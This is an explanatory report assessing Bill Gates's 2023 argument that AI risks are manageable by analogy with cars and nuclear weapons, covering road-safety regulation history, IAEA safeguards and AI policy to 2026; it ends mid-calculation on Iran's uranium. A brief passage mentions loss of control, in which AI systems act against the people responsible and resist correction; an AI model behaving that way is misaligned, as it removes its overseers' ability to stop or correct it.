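# Bill Gates's argument from history that AI risks are manageable

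## Gates's 2023 essay and the argument it makes

Bill Gates's argument from history is that people can manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because they have already managed the risks of earlier inventions such as cars, nuclear weapons, personal computers and the internet. He made it in an essay published on his website on 11 July 2023, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. Its subtitle is "The world has learned a lot about handling problems caused by breakthrough innovations." Gates no longer thinks the comparison holds, though he says many other people still make it.

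Gates co-founded Microsoft, the software company behind Windows, and has worked full time at giving his fortune away since 2008. He had been meeting with the team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, since 2016, and in mid-2022 he challenged them to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American school students. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, an essay from March 2023, Gates recalls that he expected this to take two or three years. They finished in a few months, and the model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. Henshall (2023), summarizing the July essay for TIME in *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI*, noted that Gates still owned part of Microsoft and that Microsoft was one of OpenAI's biggest investors. Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, put the investment at $13 billion.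 This financial interest is a fair reason to read him with care, but it doesn't settle whether he was right, because his argument rests on public history that anyone can check.

### Five risks and their precedents

Gates begins with three questions he thinks people are asking: what happens to workers who lose their jobs to a machine, whether AI could affect an election, and what happens if a future AI decides to get rid of humans. He calls the questions fair and answers them together by arguing that inventions have brought new dangers before and people have managed them. His main example is the car. The first crash came soon after the first cars, and people responded with speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and drunk-driving laws rather than a ban. He thought AI in 2023 was at about the same stage as cars before speed limits and seat belts.

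In this report, a precedent is an earlier technology that Gates offers as a guide to AI, together with its harms and what people did about them. His essay has three themes. The first is that many of AI's problems have a precedent. The second is that AI can help manage many of the problems it causes. The third is that lawmakers will have to adapt old laws and write new ones, as they did when fraud moved online. Gates's own hedge in the first theme, "many", is sensible because the essay gives no precedent for one of the five risks it discusses.

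Gates starts with deepfakes (AI-fabricated audio, images or video of real people) and misinformation. People have spread lies in books and leaflets for centuries, he writes, and word processors, laser printers, email and social networks made it much easier. AI lets almost anyone add convincing sound and pictures. In his examples, a parent gets a voice message that sounds like their kidnapped child and demands $1,000 within ten minutes, or a video of a candidate robbing a bank spreads on election morning and news outlets need several hours to prove it false. Gates is encouraged by how people adapted to email scams. For years people fell for the "Nigerian prince" who promised a fortune in return for their credit card number, but most eventually learned to look twice. He also has hopes for detection software from Intel and from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, though he expects a continuing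 cycle of new detectors and countermeasures. He predicts, "It won't be a perfect success, but we won't be helpless either."

The second risk is attacks on people and governments. Hackers find flaws in software by trial and error, and so do the security teams that want to fix those flaws first. Every patch, a software update that removes a flaw, represents many hours of this searching on both sides. AI speeds up the search for everyone, and it helps criminals turn public information about someone's job and friends into a more persuasive fraudulent email. Gates wants defenders to have the best tools early. He uses the same point against a pause in AI development, which Elon Musk and others were then demanding: criminals won't stop, so the people working against them can't afford to either. (He has since come round to wanting AI to go more slowly.)

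Governments have a version of this problem. Each wants the strongest cyberweapons to deter the others, which could start a race that leaves everyone worse off. Gates looks for a precedent in the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the treaties, inspections and export controls meant to limit the number of states with nuclear weapons. He grants that it "has its faults" but credits it with preventing the all-out nuclear war his generation feared. He suggests that governments consider a global body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

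Gates's nuclear precedent concerns weapons and the treaties about them. The essay doesn't mention power stations, so summaries that list nuclear power among his examples are wrong. Pringle correctly reported that the precedent was about weapons, but she overstated the comparison when she wrote that Gates likened chatbots to nuclear weapons, since he compared two arms races. The mistake about nuclear power matters because engineers have studied reactor accidents and changed their designs in response, whereas all-out nuclear war has never happened. Crediting a treaty with preventing such a war is therefore a claim about what would have happened without the treaty.

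On jobs, the third risk, Gates expected AI at first to help people do their existing work faster, and later to write their emails and manage their inboxes. He guessed that the upheaval would be at least as big as the one personal computers brought, but less dramatic than the Industrial Revolution. Word processors changed office work without abolishing it, and employers and employees adapted. He said demand for teachers, nurses and carers would never go away. He also wanted governments and businesses to avoid the kind of disruption caused by the decline of manufacturing jobs in the United States. That decline is the one plain failure in his history, and it fits poorly with his claim that people came out of earlier upheavals better off.

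The fourth risk, bias and invented facts, is the one for which Gates gives no historical precedent. He explains that the models find patterns in enormous amounts of text and produce words that tend to go together. They therefore absorb prejudices in the text, and they can present falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. His example is a travel plan for Tanzania that includes a hotel that doesn't exist. Some researchers thought hallucinations were inherent in the technology, but Gates disagreed and pointed to OpenAI's work on the problem. On bias, he compares AI to a thoughtful person who notices that they tend to picture doctors as men and deliberately corrects for it. Because he compares AI to a person rather than an earlier technology, the argument from history doesn't support his optimism about this risk, which depends on engineers solving the problems.

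The last worry Gates addresses is that students won't learn to write because AI will do it for them. As a precedent, he cites the spread of calculators in the 1970s and 1980s, when some mathematics teachers feared students would stop learning basic arithmetic and others focused on the thinking behind it. He quotes an English teacher, Cherie Shields, who was using ChatGPT with her class for outlines and feedback. He also suggests having students check the facts in articles written by AI.

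Gates still wants governments and companies to act on AI's risks. He asks governments to build up expertise and to make clear which deepfakes are legal and how their makers should label them. He wants companies to tell customers when they are dealing with a machine, and he warns that everyone needs "to move fast".

### What Gates left out

Gates confines the essay to risks "that are already present or soon will be". He leaves out what happens when someone builds artificial general intelligence, an AI that can learn any subject or task, unlike the "purpose-built" systems of 2023. This might happen, he writes, "in a decade or a century". He asks whether such a system would set its own goals, whether those goals would conflict with humanity's, and whether anyone should build it at all. He doesn't pursue these questions because he thinks that considering long-term risks shouldn't come at the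 expense of immediate ones.

This is a reason about where to direct attention, and Gates gave no grounds in July for thinking the long-term risks are small. His better-known line, that AI running out of control was "no more urgent today" than it had been a few months before, comes from his March essay. He did give a reason there, which was that none of the recent breakthroughs had brought AI that sets its own goals substantially closer. The subject he was putting off is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop or correct them.

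The limit Gates sets on his argument is a bit less clear than it looks. One of his three opening questions is about an AI that wants to get rid of humanity, and he answers it, like the other two, by observing that people have handled new threats before. A reader who stopped there would think the argument covered that case. I think it's fairer to apply the limit he states a little later, but it's easy to see why people read the argument more broadly.

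Gates did not dismiss the risk of extinction. On 30 May 2023, six weeks before the essay, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence calling that risk "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) carried the text the same day. The signatories listed on the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* include "Bill Gates, Gates Ventures". According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, staff verified signatories by email or personal contact. In the same press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, also appealed to the nuclear precedent, saying that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. Gates found the precedent reassuring, whereas Hendrycks used it to stress how much work remained.

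By January 2025 Gates had changed his mind about when artificial general intelligence would arrive. investingLive's *Bill Gates says prior macro-economic analogies don't apply to AI* reports that he told Wired he "absolutely" expected it in the next few years. Eighteen months earlier, he had left it out of his essay because it was perhaps a century away, a reason that no longer applied.

### The argument in steps

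Taken apart, the reasoning of the 2023 essay runs like this:

1. AI creates new threats, and five of them are already here or close.
2. Earlier inventions created new threats too.
3. People brought those threats under control and came out better off. **This is the step that carries the weight.** In Gates's words, "we have done it before".
4. AI's threats are like the earlier ones in whatever made the earlier ones controllable.
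5. So people can probably control AI's threats as well, provided they move fast.

Step 3 gets the mark because Gates explicitly says that having done it before is the best reason for optimism. Nobody had managed the risks of AI before 2023, so "it" has to mean something like "this sort of thing", and a doubter will question whether AI is this sort of thing. Step 4 is the missing assumption. Gates never states it in general form, but he argues for it case by case when he compares an AI risk to a precedent.

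Critics can resist Gates's conclusion in two ways. They can dispute the record, which requires historical evidence that people managed cars or email fraud less well, more slowly, or with more luck than he suggests. Or they can accept the record and argue that AI differs from cars in a way that makes the comparison fail, which requires evidence about AI.

Gates doesn't define "manageable", but his examples show that he counts a technology as managed when society keeps it, limits the damage and ends up better off on balance. People still die in car crashes and lose money to email scams. This is a low standard, though a reasonable one for most things. It makes his conclusion easier to defend for the risks he discusses, but it doesn't clearly apply to a disaster that leaves nobody alive to be better off.

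### Gates's rejection of the analogy

Gates has rejected the analogy on three occasions. In a January 2025 Wired interview, he told people who wanted to look back at earlier technological revolutions that the past "is no guide for this one". In his next long essay, which Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) dates to 26 August 2026, he wrote that "analogies to the effects of past innovations are misleading". The line also appears in the essay's abridged reprint, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*. *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) reports that he published an open letter to American lawmakers on 4 December 2026. In that letter, *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he calls the comparison with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading".

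Of the three remarks, only the one in Wired directly contradicts the 2023 essay, because it mocks the inference from "that all worked out" to "this will too". In 2026 Gates was mostly objecting to people who use the past to predict how large and how quick the change will be, since AI spreads faster than earlier tools and can stand in for human thought. Someone could accept this objection and still believe that the equivalents of speed limits and inspectors will work. Gates no longer cites history as reassurance, but he still draws on it for policy designs. Among the longer extracts from the August essay, Gates (2026), in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, cites nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements protecting the ozone layer as models for a new international body.

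### Four questions to put to each precedent

Gates has since dropped the argument, but his change of mind doesn't alter the history of cars or calculators, and the argument could still be sound. That depends on whether AI's threats share the features that let people control the earlier ones. Four questions help identify those features.

1. Did the harm show early, and in a form people could count? A car crash leaves a wreck and often a body, and a government can compare one year's deaths with the next. Nobody can easily count the voters whom a fake video persuaded.
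2. Could people survive a failure and correct it? Most of the rules Gates praises came after something had gone wrong. Learning that way needs mistakes small enough to leave someone in a position to learn from them.
3. How long did the rules take, compared with the spread of the technology? A law that arrives after thirty years may do very well if the invention needed fifty to reach most households, and do almost nothing if it needed three.
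4. Did the source of the harm adapt against the rules? A sharp bend in the road doesn't study the speed limit and look for a way round it. A scammer does something very like that, and so does a state that wants a bomb.

The most reassuring precedent would be one where the damage was visible at once, no single failure was fatal to the whole enterprise, the rules kept up, and the danger did not change while people worked on it. Gates's first example is the car, which seems about as good a precedent as possible on the last point. Many drivers were careless, but no opponent was working to defeat speed limits.

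## Cars: speed limits, seat belts and how long they took

Gates used speed limits and seat belt rules to mark the end of the car's uncertain early years, but in the United States they came 67 years apart. Connecticut limited the speed of cars in 1901, and the federal government first required belts in new cars in 1968. By the end of 1967, crashes had killed about 1.6 million Americans, according to the yearly totals in economic historian Louis Cain's *Motor vehicle traffic fatalities and fatality rates*. Gates's short history of the car is accurate, but he leaves out the dates, which matter a good deal to anyone applying it to AI.

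### From the first death to the first belt law

On 13 September 1899 an electric taxi struck and killed Henry Bliss as he stepped off a streetcar in New York. Most histories name him as the first American killed by a motor vehicle. The country had about 8,000 registered vehicles in 1900, and they killed 36 people that year.

States moved quickly to regulate drivers. In 1901 Connecticut limited cars to 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 elsewhere. Massachusetts and Missouri began to license drivers in 1903, and New York passed the first drunk-driving law in 1910. But getting a licence often took little more than a fee and a form, and South Dakota didn't make new drivers take a test until 1959.

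For half a century, carmakers and most officials blamed crashes on bad drivers and bad roads rather than on the cars themselves. This explanation was partly true, and it suited the carmakers. When Ford promoted seat belts and padded dashboards in 1956, Chevrolet outsold it, and the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. Wisconsin nevertheless began requiring front seat belts in new cars in 1961.

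Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked the industry's view in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. He drew attention to the "second collision", in which a passenger's body hits the steering column or the windscreen a moment after the car hits something else. Engineers could make that collision much less deadly however badly people drove, he argued, and the manufacturers already knew how. General Motors, whose Chevrolet Corvair filled his first chapter, hired private detectives to look into his life. Its president apologized to a Senate committee in March 1966, and the scandal helped a safety bill through Congress. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September. (A federal study later found the Corvair about as safe as comparable cars, so Nader's most famous example was a weak one, though his general point has held up.)

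The first federal safety standards took effect in 1968 and required seat belts in every new car. Getting people to wear them took decades, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2022). In the early 1980s only about one front-seat occupant in seven wore a belt. Regulators had already tried requiring an interlock on 1974 models that stopped the car from starting until the people in front fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress barred the requirement within a year. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear belts. By 2024 belt use in front seats had reached 91.2%, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

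Airbags also took decades to become mandatory. Federal regulators first proposed requiring them, or something equivalent, in 1969, and carmakers fought the idea through several administrations. The Supreme Court wrote in 1983 that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". Every new car had to have them from the 1998 model year.

The table lists the main rules alongside the size of the problem when each was introduced. The vehicle counts are Cain's figures for yearly deaths divided by his death rates per registered vehicle.

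| Year | Rule | Registered vehicles | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | First state speed limit for cars | about 15,000 | 31.8 |
| 1903 | First state driving licences | about 33,000 | 25.4 |
| 1910 | First drunk-driving law | about 470,000 | 44.7 |
| 1966 | Federal vehicle safety act | about 94 million | 5.5 |
| 1968 | Belts in all new cars | about 101 million | 5.3 |
| 1984 | First law on wearing belts | about 166 million | 2.6 |

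Americans began regulating drivers when cars were still a novelty for the rich, but did not regulate carmakers until there was about one vehicle for every two people. "We adopted rules" describes both, but only the rules for drivers came early.

### How much safer driving became

In 1923 American motor vehicles killed 18.65 people for every 100 million miles driven, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that the rate was 1.10 in 2025, with 36,640 deaths.

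A short calculation gives a sense of the change. Americans drove about 3,324 billion miles in 2025, which is 33,240 lots of 100 million. At the 1923 rate:

33,240 × 18.65 ≈ 620,000 deaths

This is about 17 times the number who died. It is not a forecast of what would have happened without rules, because people would not have driven so much on roads that dangerous.

The comparison also mixes two ways of counting. NHTSA counts only deaths on public roads within 30 days of the crash, while the Council uses death certificates and includes some later deaths and some off public roads. For 2023 the Council counted 44,762 deaths and NHTSA 41,025, a gap of about 9%. The choice of series matters little next to the long-term decline. In the Council's series alone, the rate fell 93% between 1923 and 2023, from 18.65 to 1.38.

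It is harder to say how much of the fall the rules caused. In Cain's figures the death rate dropped by three-quarters, from 21.02 in 1923 to 5.30 in 1965, before any federal standard for vehicles existed. That is a fall of about 3.3% a year. From 1965 to 2025 the rate fell by a further four-fifths, or about 2.6% a year. Better roads, more experienced drivers and better emergency medicine evidently caused much of the fall. But the early improvement had stopped by the time Congress acted. The rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, while yearly deaths climbed by 40%. Ten years after the act the rate was down to 3.25.

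In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. An older estimate found that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts accounted for 329,715 of those, more than half, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015).

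These are NHTSA's estimates of the effects of its own rules. In the older study, the agency took the deaths that happened and used its estimates of how well each device works to calculate how many more people would have died in cars without any of the equipment. Manufacturers introduced some of that equipment voluntarily or before a rule required it. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), written for NHTSA, separated the effect of the rules from that of voluntary adoption and attributed 63% of the net benefits to the federal requirements. It estimated total benefits at $17.3 trillion, including the value of lost quality of life, against costs of a little over $1 trillion. Even if the benefit estimate were several times too high, the benefits would still be well above the costs.

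Still, adding NHTSA's 40,000 prevented deaths to the 36,355 people who died in 2019 gives a rate of about 2.3 per 100 million miles, which is double the actual rate but far below the 18.65 of 1923. Most of the improvement since then therefore came from something other than the equipment in the car. Many partial measures brought the rate down, and no single rule accounted for most of the drop.

The gains can also reverse. Yearly US deaths rose during the pandemic, from 36,355 in 2019 to 43,230 in 2021, and took until 2025 to come back down. They were still falling in early 2026, when the first-quarter rate was 0.99 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). Things are much worse outside rich countries. The World Health Organization estimated that road crashes killed about 1.19 million people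 worldwide in 2021, around nine in ten of them in low- and middle-income countries. Those countries have had the American and European examples to copy for decades, but knowing which rules work hasn't been enough to get them adopted and enforced everywhere.

### Harm that people could count and survive

The harm cars did showed early and could be counted, which is the main reason rules could improve. In 2025 crashes killed about 100 Americans a day, or roughly 3,000 a month. If the deaths were independent of one another, chance alone would move the monthly total by about 55 either way, which is under 2%, so a rule that cut deaths by 10% would stand out quite quickly. In 1974, when fuel was short and the country had a new national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, deaths fell from 55,096 to 46,049 in a single year, a drop that was obvious without careful statistics.

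Crashes also leave evidence of their causes. Since 1975 the federal government has taken a yearly census of fatal crashes that records the type of crash, vehicle and road, along with details about the driver. In 1995 IIHS began crash tests, designed from research on which kinds of crash killed the most people, to push carmakers beyond the federal minimum. A carmaker could redesign the part that failed, and a few years later the census would show whether the change had helped. The census began seven years after the first standards, so good measurement came late even for harm this visible.

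Society could also survive a failure and correct it. Even the worst road crash devastates dozens of families but leaves the rest of society functioning. Regulators could make mistakes too. The 1974 seat belt interlock failed, but it only irritated people for about a year before lawmakers dropped it. A danger that appears once in fifty years, or only once, doesn't give people a steady supply of small, separate failures to learn from.

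### Did drivers adapt against the rules?

Drivers respond to how safe their cars are. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that this response had cancelled out the new standards. He reasoned that drivers trade safety against other things, such as arriving sooner. A belt or a padded dashboard makes a crash less dangerous to the driver, who can then go faster and take more chances. This would cause more crashes. People inside the car might be about as safe as before, but pedestrians, who get no added protection, would be in more danger.

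Peltzman tested this by using the years before 1966 to predict what death rates would have been without the new rules, then comparing the prediction with what happened. Engineering studies of the time implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the required devices, but he found no overall reduction in deaths. His data over time suggested that the rules had saved some vehicle occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

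If he was right, the best example in Gates's essay is close to worthless, because the rules changed who died but not how many people died. Later work has mostly gone against the strong version of this claim. In a 2003 study, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as their belt laws came in. They found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by a good deal less than NHTSA's figure, and they found no significant sign of more careless driving. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit's 2007 study of NASCAR racing did find that drivers took more risks as their cars became safer, though not enough to cancel the gain.

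The pedestrian figures in the IIHS tables support the same conclusion. Pedestrian deaths fell from 7,516 in 1975 to 4,109 in 2009, while Americans more than doubled their driving and belt use went from rare to normal. If drivers had been passing their risk on to pedestrians, deaths should have risen. They have risen since, to 7,080 in 2024. *Motor Vehicle Safety* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) linked an increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths to the growing number of SUVs. This mechanism differs from Peltzman's because the danger comes from the vehicle's shape and weight, but in both cases people outside the car are harmed.

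Drivers adapted a little, but the rules kept most of their effect. NHTSA's method ignores this adaptation, because it takes driving as it is and estimates what would happen without the equipment, which is one reason to treat 860,000 as the high end. Manufacturers were more determined and spent years lobbying and litigating against rules they disliked. But they fought in public and eventually lost, and no carmaker wanted its customers to crash.

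### Rules and spread, for cars and for AI

The car is a poor model for how quickly rules follow the spread of a technology. The United States had about 27 million registered vehicles by 1929, nearly one per household, but the first binding federal standard for them came 39 years later.

Regulation has come sooner for AI than it did for cars. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer general-purpose models to document them, and the makers of the most powerful ones to test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, which oversees these duties, couldn't punish anyone for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide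 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforceable rules on model makers therefore came three years and eight months after ChatGPT, while the equivalent for American cars took about seventy years.

The United States has moved less steadily. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. PPC Land (2026) describes the order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 as closely mirroring the one he had revoked, but the new one is voluntary. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An earlier draft included a 90-day review, which *Trump quietly signs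 a downsized AI executive order* (The Next Web) describes as mandatory, though accounts differ.

The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has intelligence and security agencies run a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. Because the test measures only cyber abilities, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen unless that model was also good at hacking.

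The White House said on 3 August that it had finalized the framework, but it didn't disclose the document, the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Gates asked GeekWire, a technology news site, what threshold the government was examining and what it would do when a model crossed it. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," he said. Under the 1966 act, by contrast, a car that fails a standard can't go on sale. In his December 2026 letter to Congress, Gates asked for something closer to that. *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists safety evaluations that companies share before release, powers for a regulator, and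 incident reporting. *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) describes the testing as a requirement. According to Stan, the letter also backs rules that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed. Carmakers in 1965 were not asking for regulation, so this difference is in AI's favour, though the calls before 21 May suggest that the AI industry is divided.

States have filled some of the gap, as Wisconsin once did with belts. California's law on the most advanced models took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state must publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027. This reporting is a first step towards the kind of count that made road safety possible. New York passed a similar law in December 2025 with a 72-hour reporting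 deadline. That same month, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The 1966 act also overrode state rules, but it replaced them with binding federal standards, which the June order doesn't do.

American policy towards AI in late 2026 therefore looks a lot like policy towards cars before 1966. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws. Like a traffic law, this governs users. AI companies are mostly trusted to behave responsibly, except where California law applies to them.

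Counting years makes AI regulation look more timely than it is, because AI's abilities change faster than those of cars did. The car of 1968 was faster and heavier than the car of 1928, but it did the same sorts of things, so a standard written late still fitted. Tests written for the chatbots of 2022 would have been of little use on the models of 2026, which can find and exploit flaws in software. To be equally timely, AI rules have to come sooner than car rules did, and lawmakers have to keep rewriting them.

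Cars also wear out. The 1968 belt rule applied only to new vehicles, but most cars without belts had been scrapped within about fifteen years. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run, doesn't wear out, so if a country adopts a good safety standard in 2028, people will still be able to run models from 2026. Gates seems to have seen this problem, at least for biology. He told GeekWire that any model able to design new molecules should have mandatory monitoring, that the rule should cover free models as well as commercial ones, and that nobody should be able to copy a model elsewhere and remove the monitoring. He called this common sense and said he hadn't seen a specific proposal to do it.

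## Nuclear weapons: treaties, inspections and an agency for AI

Gates credited the non-proliferation regime with preventing all-out nuclear war, but the treaty at its centre limits how many states have the bomb and puts almost no limits on the states that could have fought such a war. Those states have avoided one mostly because of deterrence (each side's fear of retaliation) and at times because of luck.

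Gates feared a race in AI cyberweapons. Its nearest nuclear parallel is the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which the treaty did not stop. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, when the treaty took effect, and more than 60,000 in 1986. The total has since dropped to around 12,000 because of the end of the Cold War and separate agreements between Washington and Moscow. A non-proliferation deal for cyberweapons might keep others from getting them while the countries that already had them went on racing.

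### The bargain behind the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire any and agrees to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

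The deal is unequal, and countries without weapons have complained for decades that the five haven't kept their side. Nearly every country has joined anyway, largely because most governments feel safer if their neighbours don't have the bomb either. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and tested its first bomb in 2006. The treaty allows any member to leave on three months' notice.

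### How inspectors keep count

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, are meant to detect, in time for other countries to react, that a state has taken enough nuclear material for a bomb out of civilian use. The process has four steps.

1. **Declaration.** The state gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it.
2. **Accounting.** Each plant keeps books on what comes in and what goes out. From time to time, usually once a year, its staff stop and measure everything on site.
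3. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the books with what they find. They count fuel rods, weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind to cover the time between visits.
4. **Report.** If something is missing and the state can't explain it, the agency's director general tells its 35-member board, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

The accounting step rests on a simple sum:

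material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg, receives 400 and ships 390, it should have 1,010 kg at the end. If its staff find 1,008, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The cause might be theft, or slightly inaccurate scales and residue in the pipes.

The IAEA judges how much missing nuclear material matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a first bomb. It also sets a time within which inspectors should notice a loss, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

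| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for noticing a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

At a very large plant, accounting records alone aren't precise enough. A factory that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

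A worse weakness in the system's first two decades was that inspectors mainly checked what a state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they regularly visited. In 1997 the IAEA's members agreed on the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to undeclared places at short notice, and the right to take swabs that reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 states have since brought it into force, but joining is voluntary.

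### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them at the time. Nine do now: the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Around thirty states have at least looked into building a bomb. South Africa built six and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

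Some of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons belongs to the United States, which protected West Germany and Japan and put heavy pressure on Taiwan and South Korea to stop their programmes. The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also hard to isolate, because countries with no interest in the bomb were the most likely to sign. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by estimating each state's general willingness to join such treaties. They still found that ratifying the treaty made a state considerably less likely to pursue weapons. The regime therefore has a good record of limiting how many states have the bomb, and the evidence would have supported Gates if he had claimed only that.

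Fewer nuclear states probably does mean a lower risk of nuclear war. Nine states form 36 pairs that could fight each other, while 25 would form 300. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, so the real gap in risk is smaller than the figures imply, but each extra arsenal also brings another set of radars, commanders and possible mistakes. (The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite, that more nuclear states would make for more cautious ones. Few governments have wanted to test this.)

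But Gates was referring to all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both had large arsenals before the treaty existed and kept them under its terms.

### Cuba in 1962 and the false alarm of 1983

The Cuban missile crisis came nearly six years before anyone signed the treaty. On 27 October 1962 American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. They didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost contact with Moscow, thought war might have started, and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, calmed him. The witnesses disagree about whether this happened underwater or just after the submarine surfaced, and about how close Savitsky came to firing.

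Soviet troops in Cuba had about 100 smaller nuclear warheads that they could have used against an invasion. Kennedy's military chiefs, who didn't know about those warheads, were urging him to bomb the island and then invade. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, found out about them thirty years later. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

The second case is a technical failure. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing, so he reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear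 forces, doubts that Petrov single-handedly prevented a war, because Soviet commanders would have wanted radar confirmation before launching. Still, the alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, when both sides were expecting the worst.

Neither the treaty nor the IAEA played any part in how these two episodes ended. Both governments' fear of war mattered, as did the fact that Arkhipov and Petrov stayed calm. Gates's claim that the regime "has prevented" all-out war is therefore wrong, or at least far too strong. The absence of such a war is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only people who survived could look back on the record.

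### The regime in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without an agreed cap for the first time in about half a century. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases. Those inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty's expiry is a failure of arms control rather than non-proliferation, but it makes the five nuclear states' promise to disarm look even less credible.

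Iran has put the inspection system itself under strain. The IAEA estimated that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The significant quantity shows what that means:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235, and 265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

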